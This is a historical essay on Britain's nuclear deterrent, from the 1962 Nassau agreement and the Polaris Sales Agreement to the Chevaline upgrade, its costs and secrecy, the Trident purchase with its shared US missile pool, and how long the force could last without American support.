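According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the next day's talks were mainly about how to word that right. Macmillan admitted that, militarily, the force would add almost nothing to an arsenal already able to blow up the world. He said Britain wanted it partly to keep "up with the Joneses" and partly so that others could not threaten it with impunity, as Nikita Khrushchev had during the Suez crisis. He rejected an American draft and insisted on the words "supreme national interest". Without agreement, he said, Britain would have to reappraise its military and political policies. Kennedy objected that American policy had always been to discredit national deterrents and that he could not start saying the opposite, but he accepted a text that included Macmillan's words.

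### What the Nassau statement says

The first four paragraphs of the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, deal with the failed alternatives. They record the half-price offer and Macmillan's refusal of both Skybolt and Hound Dog. Kennedy could use this record to answer the charge that he had left Britain with nothing. Paragraph 5 introduces Polaris as a question for the whole alliance.

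Paragraph 6 follows the British idea of a joint force. The two countries would start by "subscribing to NATO some part of the forces already in existence", including British bombers and American strategic forces, with targets set by NATO plans. The paragraph does not require mixed crews or a new command.

Paragraph 7 appears to follow the American idea. The purpose of supplying Polaris "must be the development of a multilateral NATO nuclear force", and both governments agreed to use their best endeavours to create one. The statement never defines "multilateral", so Ball could read it as mixed crews and Macmillan as national contingents under a common plan.

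Under the bargain in paragraph 8, the United States would make Polaris missiles available, without warheads, "on a continuing basis", which committed it to more than a single delivery. Britain would build the submarines and supply the warheads. The British submarines would be assigned "in the same way" as the forces in paragraph 6, so they too would remain under national command.

Under the Nassau statement, Britain's submarines, and American forces at least equal to them, would be available for inclusion in a multilateral force. The supreme national interests clause committed Britain to using its submarines for the defence of the alliance in all circumstances "except where H.M.G. may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". The decision therefore belongs to H.M.G. (Her Majesty's Government) alone. The statement does not require Britain to consult the United States or NATO, give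 notice or prove that an emergency exists. Macmillan had complained during the talks that nobody could say what made an emergency "dire", and the final wording avoids that problem by specifying who decides and leaving the circumstances open.

The proviso is hard to reconcile with Ball's version of the multilateral force. A government cannot easily withdraw a submarine whose crew comes from several countries, and Ball wanted no right of withdrawal at all. If Britain could take its submarines back, they had to keep British crews, so the Americans had accepted a condition that ruled out their preferred design for those submarines, though they could still hope for it under paragraph 7.

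The last two paragraphs praise the unity of the alliance and promise stronger conventional forces. Kennedy had asked for this promise because he did not want conventional forces cut to make room for the submarines.

### What assignment to NATO meant

Assignment to NATO meant that alliance planners could count on the British force and give it targets, while the British government kept command. If NATO wanted to destroy an airfield in the western Soviet Union, for example, its planners could assign the airfield to a British missile and use an American one elsewhere. They could also time the attacks so that one country's bombers did not fly into another's explosions. But the order to fire the British missile still had to come from London. Macmillan told Kennedy that Royal Navy officers would expect their orders from a British minister.

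British bombers already worked this way, since in wartime they were to operate in co-ordination with the US Strategic Air Command. The Ministry of Defence (1962) recorded McNamara as saying, three months before Nassau, that he could tolerate British "independent political control coupled with integrated targeting" because the two countries had the same basic outlook and aims. He would not assume the same of France. On command and targeting, Nassau therefore extended an existing practice from bombers to submarines. In May 1963 Britain assigned its V-bombers, and the United States three Polaris submarines, to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general.

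The general could plan for the use of British weapons but could not launch them. Britain also kept its own plans for a war in which it had to act alone. It had sized its force on that basis, judging that being able to destroy twenty Soviet cities would deter almost as well as being able to destroy forty.

### Was the proviso more than a form of words?

Sceptics could point to Macmillan's own description of the deterrent. When Kennedy asked how he would answer questions about its independence, Macmillan proposed to call it an independent British contribution to the nuclear defence of the West, and Kennedy noticed that the stress fell on "contribution". The Spectator saw the agreement as a compromise that got Macmillan out of political difficulty. Labour argued in the 1964 election campaign that the force would not be independent, British or a deterrent, but it kept the submarines once in office.

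It is also hard to think of a case in which Britain would use the proviso. Macmillan mentioned Kuwait, which Iraq had threatened in 1961, and Kennedy replied drily that he assumed Britain did not intend to use nuclear weapons against the Iraqi leader. Macmillan's question about a Chinese attack on Hong Kong was better, because a force committed wholly to NATO would have had no role there. The case that mattered most to Britain was a Soviet threat in which the United States stood aside, and a British government in that position would be unlikely to base its decision on the wording of a communiqué.

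But Britain's ability to fire came from British crews, British warheads and a chain of command that ended in London. That objection mistakenly attributes it to the proviso, which protected these arrangements in later negotiations. Ball and his colleagues wanted a force from which nobody could withdraw, and Britain would have lost its operational independence by agreeing to one. Macmillan instead got written American consent to Britain's right to withdraw, at a time when the president's stated policy was to discredit national forces. That is a substantial concession, even if no prime minister ever has to rely on it.

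The proviso Macmillan secured gave Britain the right to use the missiles on its own, but it did not make Britain independent in procurement. Britain could not replace the missiles by itself, and nothing in the statement obliged the United States to keep supplying spares and replacements if Britain used the missiles against American wishes.

### The Polaris Sales Agreement

The two governments turned the statement into a treaty on 6 April 1963. Unlike the 1958 agreement, the Foreign Office's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) creates a duty to supply. Under it, the United States "shall provide" missiles and Britain "shall purchase" them.

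| Subject | Main terms | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Missiles without warheads, launch, fire-control and navigation equipment, spares, manuals and training, in the types and quantities Britain requires | I, III |
| Later improvements | Each government shares its own developments of the system with the other | IV |
| British share | Britain provides the submarines and warheads; the agreement excludes American submarine reactors | V |
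| Quality | Same standards and inspections as for the US Navy's missiles | VI, VII |
| Price | The American contract price plus a 5 per cent research levy, paid in dollars | XI |
| Third parties | Britain needs American consent to give anyone else access to the missiles or information about them | XIV |

Article VI gave Britain some protection against the problem it had met with Skybolt. American factories would build the British missiles on the same production lines as the US Navy's, to the same documents and under the same contract terms, so the United States would find it hard to neglect the British order. The protection would last only while the US Navy kept using Polaris, and in 1963 Britain had no say in how long that would be.

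Article I makes the sale subject to the Nassau understandings on British submarines, which brings the proviso into the treaty. It does not cite paragraph 7, which says that the purpose must be a multilateral force. In a letter of the same date, Rusk (1963) confirmed that the United States would continue to supply missiles even if other parts of the Nassau plan could not be carried out. His assurance covered failure "for reasons beyond the control and decision of either Government", so it would not clearly have protected Britain if Britain itself had caused the plan to fail. The allies never created the multilateral force, but Britain still received its missiles.

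The treaty has no expiry date and no withdrawal clause. International law does not normally let a state withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. British officials still did not regard the supply as guaranteed. The 1987 memorandum to the defence secretary, transcribed in *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (Stewart, 2024), called the American obligations "as tight as the UK could reasonably expect" and better than those in ordinary American arms sales, but warned that there could be no guarantee against termination if an American administration thought the arrangement was harming its interests.

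### The submarines, and the freedom to build missiles

British planners calculated that matching the planned Skybolt force would take eight submarines with sixteen missiles each. In January 1963 ministers settled for four submarines, at an estimated cost of £314 million by 1972–73. The government that took office in 1964 dropped a later plan for a fifth. Britain chose the newest version of the Polaris missile, the A3, which had a range of about 4,600 kilometres and could carry three warheads.

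HMS Resolution began Britain's first Polaris patrol in June 1968, and the Royal Navy took over the main nuclear role from the air force the following year. The shipyards delivered the four submarines on time and under budget. As a purchase, Polaris was a success, and it gave Britain a force that was much harder to find and destroy than bombers on an airfield.

Nothing in the treaty's sixteen articles or the Nassau statement barred Britain from building its own missiles. The treaty does limit how Britain can use American designs. Britain can use the manuals and drawings to make what it needs to maintain, repair and modify its equipment, but this is not a licence to manufacture Polaris, so a British missile would have had to be largely a British design.

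The Joint Chiefs had written that joining Skybolt "required" Britain to reject Blue Streak, but British ministers decided to drop Blue Streak before Eisenhower agreed to sell Skybolt, because they thought Blue Streak was vulnerable and expected to find something better in America. After 1963 they had even less reason to develop their own missile, because Britain could buy a finished one for little more than the US Navy paid, while a domestic one would have taken years to develop at Britain's own expense. These terms made a British missile look like a waste of money, so the Americans did not need to forbid one.

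## Why did Britain upgrade Polaris by itself, and what did Chevaline cost?

Britain's Polaris submarines would be hard for the Soviet Union to find, but by the late 1960s British planners doubted that their warheads would get through to Moscow, because the Soviet Union was building anti-missile defences around the city. American missiles would have overwhelmed those defences in a joint attack. But Macmillan had insisted at Nassau on the right to fire alone, and a British attack might consist only of what one submarine could launch. Britain responded with Chevaline, a new front end for the Polaris missile that took more than a decade to develop and entered service in 1982.

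### The aim of being able to destroy Moscow

Officials called this aim the Moscow criterion. In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, set two levels of damage that it thought Soviet leaders would find unacceptable, the loss of five cities and the loss of twenty. Both levels included Moscow. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a disarmament group's study of the official files, links the lower level to the idea that Britain could aim to weaken the Soviet Union relative to the United States. If the Soviet Union had destroyed Britain and lost five cities in return, it would still have had to face an undamaged United States.

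Helen Parr's *The British Decision to Upgrade Polaris, 1970–4* (2013) treats the acceptance of this criterion by Edward Heath's Conservative government as a continuation of earlier Cold War policy. A 1972 study for the Ministry of Defence went further, taking the position of the defences as a sign of what the Soviet Union valued most and concluding that British missiles should be able to penetrate them. In 1977 Michael Quinlan, a senior ministry official, argued that giving up this ability would concede "effective sanctuary" to tens of thousands of square miles around Moscow. On this reasoning, the Soviet Union could raise the cost of the British deterrent by building new defences.

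Britain's original Polaris missiles each released three warheads on the same path, and the warheads stayed fairly close together. The Soviet interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, carried a large nuclear warhead designed to explode above the atmosphere, and a single explosion might disable all three. A 1972 US–Soviet treaty allowed up to 100 interceptors around Moscow. A British submarine carried sixteen missiles, so the defenders could have fired several interceptors at each cluster of warheads.

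Britain had no assured answer to this problem for most of the 1970s. According to Stoddart's *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'*, the Chiefs of Staff recommended in 1975–76 that Polaris be retargeted, years before Chevaline was ready. The Moscow criterion nevertheless survived. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes Moscow as still the main informal target of the British Trident force.

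### Hardened warheads and decoys

Chevaline cut each missile's warheads from three to two and used the freed space and weight for equipment to confuse the defence. One warhead sat on the missile's second stage, as before. The other travelled on a small manoeuvring spacecraft, the penetration aid carrier, which also released 27 decoys. The designers disguised the warheads so that they looked like the decoys on radar. A full salvo from one submarine would have presented more than 450 objects to a defence with at most 100 interceptors. Both warheads from a missile still went to the same target.

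The designers also had to protect the warheads from the radiation of nearby nuclear explosions. They developed a new, more resistant fission trigger and kept the fusion stage of the old Polaris warhead. To make the casing, British engineers wove quartz thread into a seamless sock, soaked it in resin and pressed it while hot. This produced a tough material that shielded the warhead from neutrons.

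American specialists saw a weakness in relying on decoys. A decoy is much lighter than a warhead, so it slows down more in the upper atmosphere. A defence with very fast radars and short-range interceptors could wait for the decoys to slow down and then attack whatever was still moving quickly. The extra equipment also cut the missile's range by roughly a fifth, to about 3,600 kilometres, so the submarines had to patrol a smaller area of sea, closer to the Soviet Union.

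### Why Britain did not buy Poseidon

The United States dealt with the same defences by building a new missile, Poseidon, which could carry ten or more warheads and send them to separate targets. When Poseidon was announced, Britain had not yet received any Polaris missiles, and Harold Wilson's Labour government had decided to keep Polaris only in November 1964. A British Academy account quotes a letter that Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, sent Wilson from Washington in January 1965. He complained that Britain's brand new weapon had gone to "the junkyard of Steptoe and Son", a television comedy about scrap dealers.

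Labour had attacked Polaris in the election, so it could not easily order a successor. Instead, government scientists began studying an improved front end for the missile, called Super Antelope. The work was still at an early stage when Heath took office in 1970.

Heath's government considered several alternatives. It could have built more submarines to keep two or three at sea, but that appeared to be the most expensive option. The Royal Navy wanted Poseidon, which would have kept it on the same missile as the US Navy, increased the missiles' range and allowed up to 208 warheads on one submarine. But Britain intended to supply its own warheads and the device that released them, so it would have needed a large development programme on top of the purchase. It was also unclear whether the new arms control treaty would let the United States transfer the technology for aiming each warhead separately.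 A compromise, first named Hybrid and then Stag, would have put Poseidon's warhead section on the existing Polaris missile.

Ministers chose Super Antelope late in 1973, against the advice of the Chiefs of Staff. The upgrade let them keep Polaris and gave work to British industry and weapons scientists. When the project needed a new name, an official telephoned London Zoo to ask for the name of an animal like a large antelope, and the zoo suggested "chevaline".

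Wilson returned to power in March 1974 and decided to continue Chevaline. Modifying Polaris suited him because he had promised no new generation of nuclear weapons and could present the work as upkeep. His successor, James Callaghan, came closer to stopping it. By 1978 costs were four times the original estimate, and the small group of ministers who dealt with nuclear policy seriously discussed cancellation. David Owen, the foreign secretary, wanted to buy American cruise missiles because they would be cheaper. A joint project with France was difficult because British analysts doubted that French warheads could survive the explosions of missile defences, and because the two countries disagreed about NATO. Callaghan continued with Chevaline, and by the end of his government it had spent so much of the money that cancelling would have saved little.

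### How much of Chevaline was American?

The idea for Chevaline came from Antelope, an American project to overwhelm a missile defence with decoys. The United States had dropped Antelope because adding warheads was becoming cheap. The missile under the new front end was also still American, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, worked on Chevaline. Britain ran the flight trials from Cape Canaveral and tested the warhead underground in Nevada.

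Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary, emphasised Britain's role when he disclosed the project to the Commons in January 1980. He said that Britain had funded and managed all of it, with American co-operation and test facilities, and that British firms had received most of the industrial work (Hansard, 1980). Declassified files suggest that more than half the total cost was spent in the United States. Both could be true if Britain paid large sums to American government agencies, but the figure makes Chevaline look much less like a British alternative to American supply. Britain's missile now differed from the one the US Navy was using, but Britain still depended on American ranges, contractors and goodwill.

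Some technology also went from Britain to the United States. The American firm Avco took a licence for the British quartz material, which was later used in American warheads. Avco also sent samples to France without British permission, and the British government went to court in the United States over it.

### What it cost

Chevaline cost about three times its first estimate after allowing for inflation. The Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending for the House of Commons, reported on the project in 1982, and its later chairman, Robert Sheldon, gave the main figures in a debate (Hansard, 1984). The project began in 1972 with an expected cost of £175 million. The latest estimate was £1,000 million, or £530 million at 1972 prices. Of the £825 million increase, about £470 million was inflation and about £355 million was real growth.

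| Estimate | Amount | Prices used |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | £175 million | 1972 |
| 1974 | £240 million | 1974 |
| Given to the committee in 1981 | About £1,000 million | Past spending as paid, the remainder at September 1980 prices |
| The same total, restated | £530 million | 1972 |

The 1974 figure comes from Viscount Trenchard, a defence minister, who told the Lords that the later increase was due to inflation and to work "at the frontiers of technology" (Hansard, 1982). Prices in Britain rose by about a quarter between 1972 and 1974, so the estimate had hardly changed in real terms when Labour approved the main funding, and almost all the real growth came afterwards.

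The ageing missiles also needed new motors. In Hansard (1985) the government put the combined cost of Chevaline and the motors at about £2,000 million in 1984–85 prices. The original Polaris programme had cost about £330 million between 1963 and 1972. Officials multiplied that figure by ten as a very rough adjustment for later prices and exchange rates. On that basis, prolonging the life of the missiles cost about 60 per cent as much as acquiring the whole force.

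### Secrecy and mismanagement

Heath's government had planned to announce the project, but the change of government in 1974 ended that plan. Wilson told his Cabinet that a "little bit of modernization was going on" and prevented an informed discussion, probably because many in his party wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons. Parr, reviewing Stoddart's research, highlights his suggestion that Wilson shielded the project from the 1975 budget cuts by keeping Denis Healey, the chancellor, out of the discussion. She calls this a serious charge that needs more evidence.

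The secrecy also extended to engineers' families. Roy Dommett worked on British missiles from Blue Streak to Chevaline, but his wife knew little about his work until he received an honour in 1991, according to the British Library (2013).

Pym mentioned a programme to modernise Polaris in June 1979, but he did not give its name and cost until the following January, in the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons for fifteen years. He still refused to say how much Britain had spent each year, explaining in a written answer in Hansard (1980) that the figures would reveal the timetable.

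The Public Accounts Committee called the project's history up to 1976 "an unhappy one" and criticised the failure to recognise and provide for the major problems of a complex and novel field. Labour ministers released money for only three to six months at a time, which was too short for a project lasting ten years. Control then passed from the Ministry of Defence's scientists to the Royal Navy, which still wanted Poseidon. The ministry considered the rear admiral in charge "pathologically anti-Chevaline", and Frank Panton, one of the two senior scientists, resigned. Panton later suggested that the ministry had handed over the project partly to stop the navy asking for Poseidon.

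Chevaline entered service in the summer of 1982 and became fully operational in 1983, five years late. Parliament got better information as a result. From July 1982 the ministry sent the committee a yearly summary of its major projects. For projects too secret to list, it agreed to inform the National Audit Office, whose head would decide when to tell the committee's chairman.

### Could Britain afford to diverge?

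Many people took Chevaline as proof that a small partner cannot afford to diverge from its supplier. The strongest evidence comes from the Polaris missile that carried it. As the US Navy retired Polaris, spare parts and repair facilities disappeared, and manufacturers had to reopen production lines at great expense for a force of four submarines. By then, the shared production lines that Britain had secured in 1963 gave it no protection. The Royal Navy had argued for using the same missile as the US Navy, and that argument later prevailed when Britain chose Trident II.

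Britain did pay for Chevaline, over about ten years, so "cannot afford" is still too strong. The £1,000 million total equalled roughly six years of running costs for the Polaris force at the 1980 rate. The failure to allow for contingencies, the short funding cycles and the feud between the navy and the scientists were British mistakes that could also have damaged a programme to put British warheads on Poseidon. A fair comparison of Chevaline with Poseidon would also include the price of the new missiles and of adapting the submarines to carry them.

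Senior members of the development team have since admitted that Chevaline was neither the best option nor, in hindsight, the cheapest. The admission is more credible because they had good reason to defend the project. But they also thought that, given the politics of the time, the only alternative to Chevaline was to do nothing. Britain could have kept the same missile as the United States only by buying a new one whenever the United States did, and in 1965 that would have meant replacing Polaris before it had arrived.

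### Did it keep Britain worth helping?

A more favourable reading is that Chevaline preserved the skills that made Britain a useful partner. The timing supports this, since American help had shrunk while Britain was not testing, and the new warhead brought British scientists back to Nevada. According to Parr, a major reason Britain continued the programme and its tests in the late 1970s seems to have been to improve its standing in the United States. Tests in 1979 produced results that mattered to the Americans, who had reason to notice designs considered "state of the art". The tests also pointed towards a lighter warhead that could fit a later American missile.

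But these benefits came from designing and testing warheads, which Britain could have done without its own decoys or its own version of Polaris. British warheads for Poseidon would have given Aldermaston similar work. Chevaline did not even use the lighter warhead of the late 1970s, because switching to it would have caused further delay.

Only Chevaline preserved the ability to build manoeuvring spacecraft and decoys, the speciality of Dommett and his colleagues at Farnborough. Britain had much less use for this ability after buying Trident, which came with an American system for releasing the warheads.

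## Who owns Britain's Trident missiles, and could Britain use them without American help?

Ministers began choosing a successor to Polaris while the cost of Chevaline was still rising, and they ruled out a purely British missile. In December 1978 a group of officials recommended Trident I, a new American missile that could send each of its warheads to a separate target. Britain instead bought a later version, Trident II, which its submarines have carried since 1994.

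### The letters of 1980 and 1982

Jimmy Carter agreed in October 1979 to supply Trident I, but he asked Margaret Thatcher to delay her formal request because he wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. His officials worried that Moscow would see the sale of multiple-warhead technology as a breach of the treaty's spirit. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any hope of Senate approval, so there was no longer a reason to wait.

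*Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom* (Carter and Thatcher, 1980) contains the two short letters that settled the political terms. On 10 July, Thatcher asked to "purchase" enough missiles for four submarines, or five if Britain preferred. The United States would supply them without warheads and "on a continuing basis", as in the Nassau agreement. She promised to assign the force to NATO, with the same exception for supreme national interests as before. Carter agreed four days later, subject to American law.

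In October 1981 Ronald Reagan decided that the US Navy would develop Trident II, and he told the British government it could buy the missile too, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1982). Trident II was a completely new design with a range of about 11,000 kilometres, compared with 7,400 for Trident I. The British officials who recommended Trident I had rejected Trident II because it would cost more and Britain did not need the extra range.

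Although its own needs had not changed, Britain switched from Trident I to Trident II in 1982, buying a larger missile than it wanted so that it would have the same one as the US Navy. In the letters that Reagan and Thatcher (1982) exchanged on 11 March, Thatcher explained that Britain had reviewed its programme because the United States was speeding up Trident II and would retire Trident I earlier than planned. If Britain had kept to Trident I, it would have become the only user of an ageing missile, as was already happening with Polaris.

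Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, set out the terms on the same day. Weinberger (1982) described the deal as a "sale" on the general pattern of the Polaris Sales Agreement, with a fixed British payment towards development. He also promised to let British firms compete with American ones for subcontracts across the programme. That October the two governments exchanged notes agreeing that every reference to Polaris in the 1963 agreement would also mean Trident II (FCDO, 1983). The United States therefore has a duty to supply the Trident missiles Britain requires.

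These documents left open what would happen when the United States replaced Trident II. Tony Blair raised the question before Britain committed to the new Dreadnought-class submarines. In *Exchange of letters between the Prime Minister and the President* (2006), he and George W. Bush agreed that Britain would join the programme to extend the missile's life. Bush wrote that any successor missile "should be" compatible with the British launch system, or adaptable to it. He also promised Britain the option of an effective delivery system for at least the life of the new submarines. Macmillan had no such assurance about Skybolt, nor did Wilson about Polaris. Bush added that the letters did not affect the terms of the two treaties, so the promise is political.

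### The shared missile pool

Britain had serviced its Polaris missiles at Coulport, a naval armaments depot in Scotland, and at first planned to service Trident there too. On 9 September 1982 John Nott, the defence secretary, announced that the Americans would service the missiles at Kings Bay, the US Navy's submarine base in Georgia. Officials expected this to save about £500 million over eight years. When an MP asked Nott to publish the terms, he refused because they were classified (Hansard, 1982).

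The decision created the missile pool that both navies share, so a missile that has been to sea on an American submarine may later go out on a British one. A British submarine crosses the Atlantic to Kings Bay, Georgia, and loads missiles that the base selects at random from the stockpile (UK Government, *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent*). It then sails to Coulport, where staff fit the British warheads. In 1997, HMS Vigilant test-fired missiles and then collected 14 unarmed ones from Kings Bay before entering service (Hansard, 1997). When missiles need an overhaul, a submarine takes them back to Kings Bay.

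Random selection gives Britain some protection, because the Americans cannot set aside their worst missiles for the Royal Navy, and any fault in the stock would also endanger their own submarines. British warheads are not part of the exchange. A minister told the Commons that no British warhead would be stored or handled at Kings Bay, and that the government did not plan to station staff there permanently (Hansard, 1988).

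Britain has title to 58 missiles, though fewer remain because each test firing uses one up. It originally meant to buy 65. In July 1996 ministers still planned to order 21 more in three batches of seven (Hansard, 1996), and by early 1997 Britain had bought 44 and contracted for another seven (Hansard). Britain evidently dropped the last batch, since 44 plus two batches of seven makes 58.

### Bought or leased?

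Britain buys its Trident missiles, according to official documents. Thatcher asked to purchase them, Weinberger wrote of a sale, and the treaty that governs the supply is a sales agreement. The most recent statement is from Luke Pollard, a defence minister, who said in February 2026 that Britain "buys title to an agreed number of a shared stock" (Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles*, 2026). None of these documents mentions rent, a lease period or a date for returning the missiles. Many people nevertheless say that Britain leases them, including Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, in his party's *Britain must end its dangerous dependence on Trump's America for nuclear deterrent* (2026). Dombey writes that Britain "rents" them.

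Britain has legal title to a number of missiles in a stock shared with the United States and may draw that many out, but it doesn't own any particular missiles. The British government calls this "mingled asset" ownership. This explains why the Federation of American Scientists writes that Britain has title to 58 missiles "but does not own them". Researchers at SIPRI used to write that Britain leased the missiles. More recently, Kristensen and Korda wrote in *British nuclear forces*, SIPRI's yearly survey, that Britain "has purchased the right to 58 missiles", which is closer to the official position.

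The idea that Britain leases its Trident missiles may come partly from the yearly bill it pays. This is a contribution to maintaining the missile stock, based on Britain's share of the missiles, according to a minister's answer reproduced in CND's *Anne-Marie Trevelyan MP questions government on Trident D-5 missile*. Britain would pay a similar charge for any missile that another country maintained for it, even one it owned outright.

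Britain legally owns its share of the Trident missiles, but people who call the arrangement a lease have a fair point about control. In 1980 the Ministry of Defence could describe the Polaris force as "entirely owned" by Britain, which could also service the missiles at home. Any part of Britain's Trident share that is not on a British submarine or at Coulport is on an American base, and legal ownership would be of little use if the US Navy refused to release it.

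### From the prime minister's decision to impact

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Pollard repeated this in 2025–26, when MPs asked whether closer co-operation with France had changed it (UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*). The order travels over British communications to a submarine with a British crew. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. One option is to put the submarine under an ally's command, so even then the United States could take charge only if a British prime minister had chosen it.

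The missiles on patrol are not aimed at anything, so the crew would have to load target co-ordinates before launch. Kristensen and Korda say this would take only moments, although the government keeps the submarines at several days' notice to fire. The targets could come from NATO's plans or Britain's own. The computers that prepare the missile for launch are part of the weapon system Britain bought from the United States. It is less clear how much of the data behind a British target plan, such as measurements of the Earth's gravity along the missile's path, originally came from American sources. Outdated data of this kind would make a missile less accurate but would not prevent its launch.

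A naval officer told The Economist, in *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026), that Britain could fire its Trident missiles "completely independently". After launch, three solid-fuel stages carry the missile above the atmosphere. It steers by its own motion sensors and by sighting on stars, so it does not need America's GPS satellites. It then releases its warheads, each inside an aeroshell that Britain buys from the United States, and they fall to their targets without further guidance.

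| Step | American consent | American data at the time | American equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister decides | No | No | None |
| The order reaches the submarine | No | No | None essential |
| The crew loads the targets | No | No, though some stored data may be American | Fire-control system |
| The submarine launches | No | No | Launch and navigation equipment |
| The missile flies | No | No | The whole missile |
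| The warhead re-enters and explodes | No | No | Aeroshell and some warhead parts |

George Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, writes in *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* that the Americans have no lock-out or veto over a British launch, though some people suspect a hidden one. An outsider cannot prove him right, but a blocking device in the missile is unlikely. The Americans do not know which missiles in the shared pool will go to Britain, so they would have to put the device in their own as well. This argument does not cover the fire-control equipment, which stays on the British submarines. For that equipment, the case against a blocking device rests on the word of British officials and their trust in their own inspections.

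Critics of Trident's independence are usually not talking about the launch. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, wrote in 2005 that research by Dan Plesch showed that "all levels of the Trident system depend on US cooperation". The right-hand column of the table supports this claim for equipment. Britain can independently operate the missiles it already holds, and the United States could take that ability away only by letting the equipment wear out.

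### What would happen after a cut-off?

In the first days after the United States withdrew its help, the submarine on patrol would be unaffected. It would have its missiles, warheads and crew, and could stay at sea for months. Because Britain owns its missiles, it would not have to return them, as a country normally must when a lease ends. Of the other three submarines, two are usually in port and could put to sea in a crisis, and one is usually in overhaul.

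British patrols have become very long, and one submarine reportedly returned in September 2023 after 195 days. In the first months without American help, the submarine taking over a patrol would have to use the missiles it already had, because no submarine could exchange missiles at Kings Bay. When the fourth submarine came out of overhaul, it would normally go to America for a test firing and a load of missiles. Without that option, it would have to take missiles from another submarine or stay out of service. Crews would also start to use up spare parts for the American launch, navigation and fire-control equipment. The equipment's software would keep running, but British engineers would find it harder to correct faults without the companies that wrote it.

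A cut-off would also end British missile tests, because British submarines fire their test missiles off Florida, on an American range and with American equipment. Britain therefore depends on the United States to find out whether its missiles work and to repeat a failed test. SIPRI's researchers note that a test failed in 2016, which the government did not disclose at the time. Another British test failed in 2024, which The Economist attributes to the American test equipment.

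Britain's Trident missiles have to go back to the United States for maintenance every few years, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, does the work. In the years after American help ended, the Royal Navy would have less confidence in each missile that passed its maintenance date, and eventually the solid fuel and electronics would be too old to trust. Britain has committed £821.5 million to extending the life of the shared stock, including £361 million for the rocket motors (Naval Technology), but it could not finish this work alone. The Dreadnought submarines would also be in difficulty, because Britain designed their missile compartment jointly with the US Navy.

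Estimates of how long the force would last without American help range from months to more than a decade. The shortest comes from the Trident Commission, a cross-party group that the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) set up in 2011 to examine whether Britain should keep its nuclear weapons (BASIC's *The Trident Commission*, 2014). Two former defence secretaries, Lord Browne and Sir Malcolm Rifkind, chaired it with Sir Menzies Campbell, a former Liberal Democrat leader. They conceded that the independence of the force was "a hostage to American goodwill" (quoted in Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission*). They judged that if the United States withdrew its co-operation completely, the force would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years" (quoted by the Russian broadcaster RT). The Guardian's Richard Norton-Taylor reported this as "months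 at best" (BASIC's *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US*), a stronger claim than the commissioners made.

| Source | How long the force would last | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trident Commission, 2014 | Probably months rather than years | The United States withdraws all co-operation, including parts for guidance and re-entry |
| The Economist, 2026 | "A few years" | Britain keeps one load of missiles at sea and another ready to relieve it |
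| UK Defence Journal | Several years, perhaps a decade or more | Britain has large stocks of spares, trained staff and its own maintenance skills |

The Economist's estimate seems the most plausible of the three. If missiles can go several years between visits to Georgia, they should not become useless within months, and the navy could stretch the interval in an emergency. The Commission could be right only if something else failed first, such as a part of the submarine's American equipment for which Britain held few spares, but the Commission's sentence does not identify such a part. Allison's estimate of a decade requires large stocks, and he does not say how large they are. He is also describing a gradual decline, whereas the Commission and The Economist seem to be estimating how long Britain could maintain a working force. Continuous patrols would probably end well before the last missile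 became unusable.

All three estimates assume a complete cut-off of American support, which many experts long thought was out of the question. The Economist's *Does Britain's nuclear deterrent have a Trump-shaped problem* (2025) quotes Malcolm Chalmers of RUSI, a defence think-tank, who wrote about ten years earlier that he saw "no prospect" of a cut-off because it would throw the whole alliance into question. The article adds that those were different times. David Manning, a former ambassador to Washington, told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that it was very difficult to imagine what Britain would do if Donald Trump ended the nuclear co-operation, though he called the scenario very hypothetical.

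Chatham House raises the more likely danger that an American government might threaten to ignore its commitments to get something else. It could do this without stopping the supply. A delay at Kings Bay or a dispute over the price of parts would reduce the number of missiles Britain could rely on while leaving the treaties in force. The United States might also put pressure on Britain over missiles and warheads together, since notes exchanged in 1963 had linked the Polaris Sales Agreement to the 1958 agreement, according to the 1987 memorandum to the defence secretary (Stewart).

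### What would a British missile cost?

Trump's second term has made this a practical question. A parliamentary report in 2026 urged the government to plan for less dependence on the United States, including in nuclear matters (Middle East Eye's *UK must have independent nuclear deterrent says major parliamentary report*). But nobody in the 2025–26 debate has produced a proper estimate for a British-built missile.

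Chatham House says only that building a British alternative would be "lengthy and expensive". Its reasoning is sound but incomplete. The United States spreads the cost of design, production and maintenance over a much larger force, while a British factory would make only a few dozen missiles.

The most quoted figure for the cost of complete procurement independence is £100 billion. Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, claims that reproducing "all the infrastructure" without America would cost more than that. His estimate is a guess. The Economist reports it without a breakdown, and he has not published his calculations. It also covers far more than a missile, since a fully separate programme would need factories for warhead parts and nuclear materials, and a new test range.

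The Economist cites the UK Government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013), which estimated that a new warhead would take 17 years to enter service if designed for Trident and 24 years if designed for a cruise missile. Both estimates cover only the warhead. A new missile would need its own programme, which might run alongside the warhead work or take longer. According to The Economist, a crash programme could be faster than the review estimated, and a cruise missile would be simpler to build than a ballistic one. But a cruise missile would need a new warhead, which Britain has nowhere to test.

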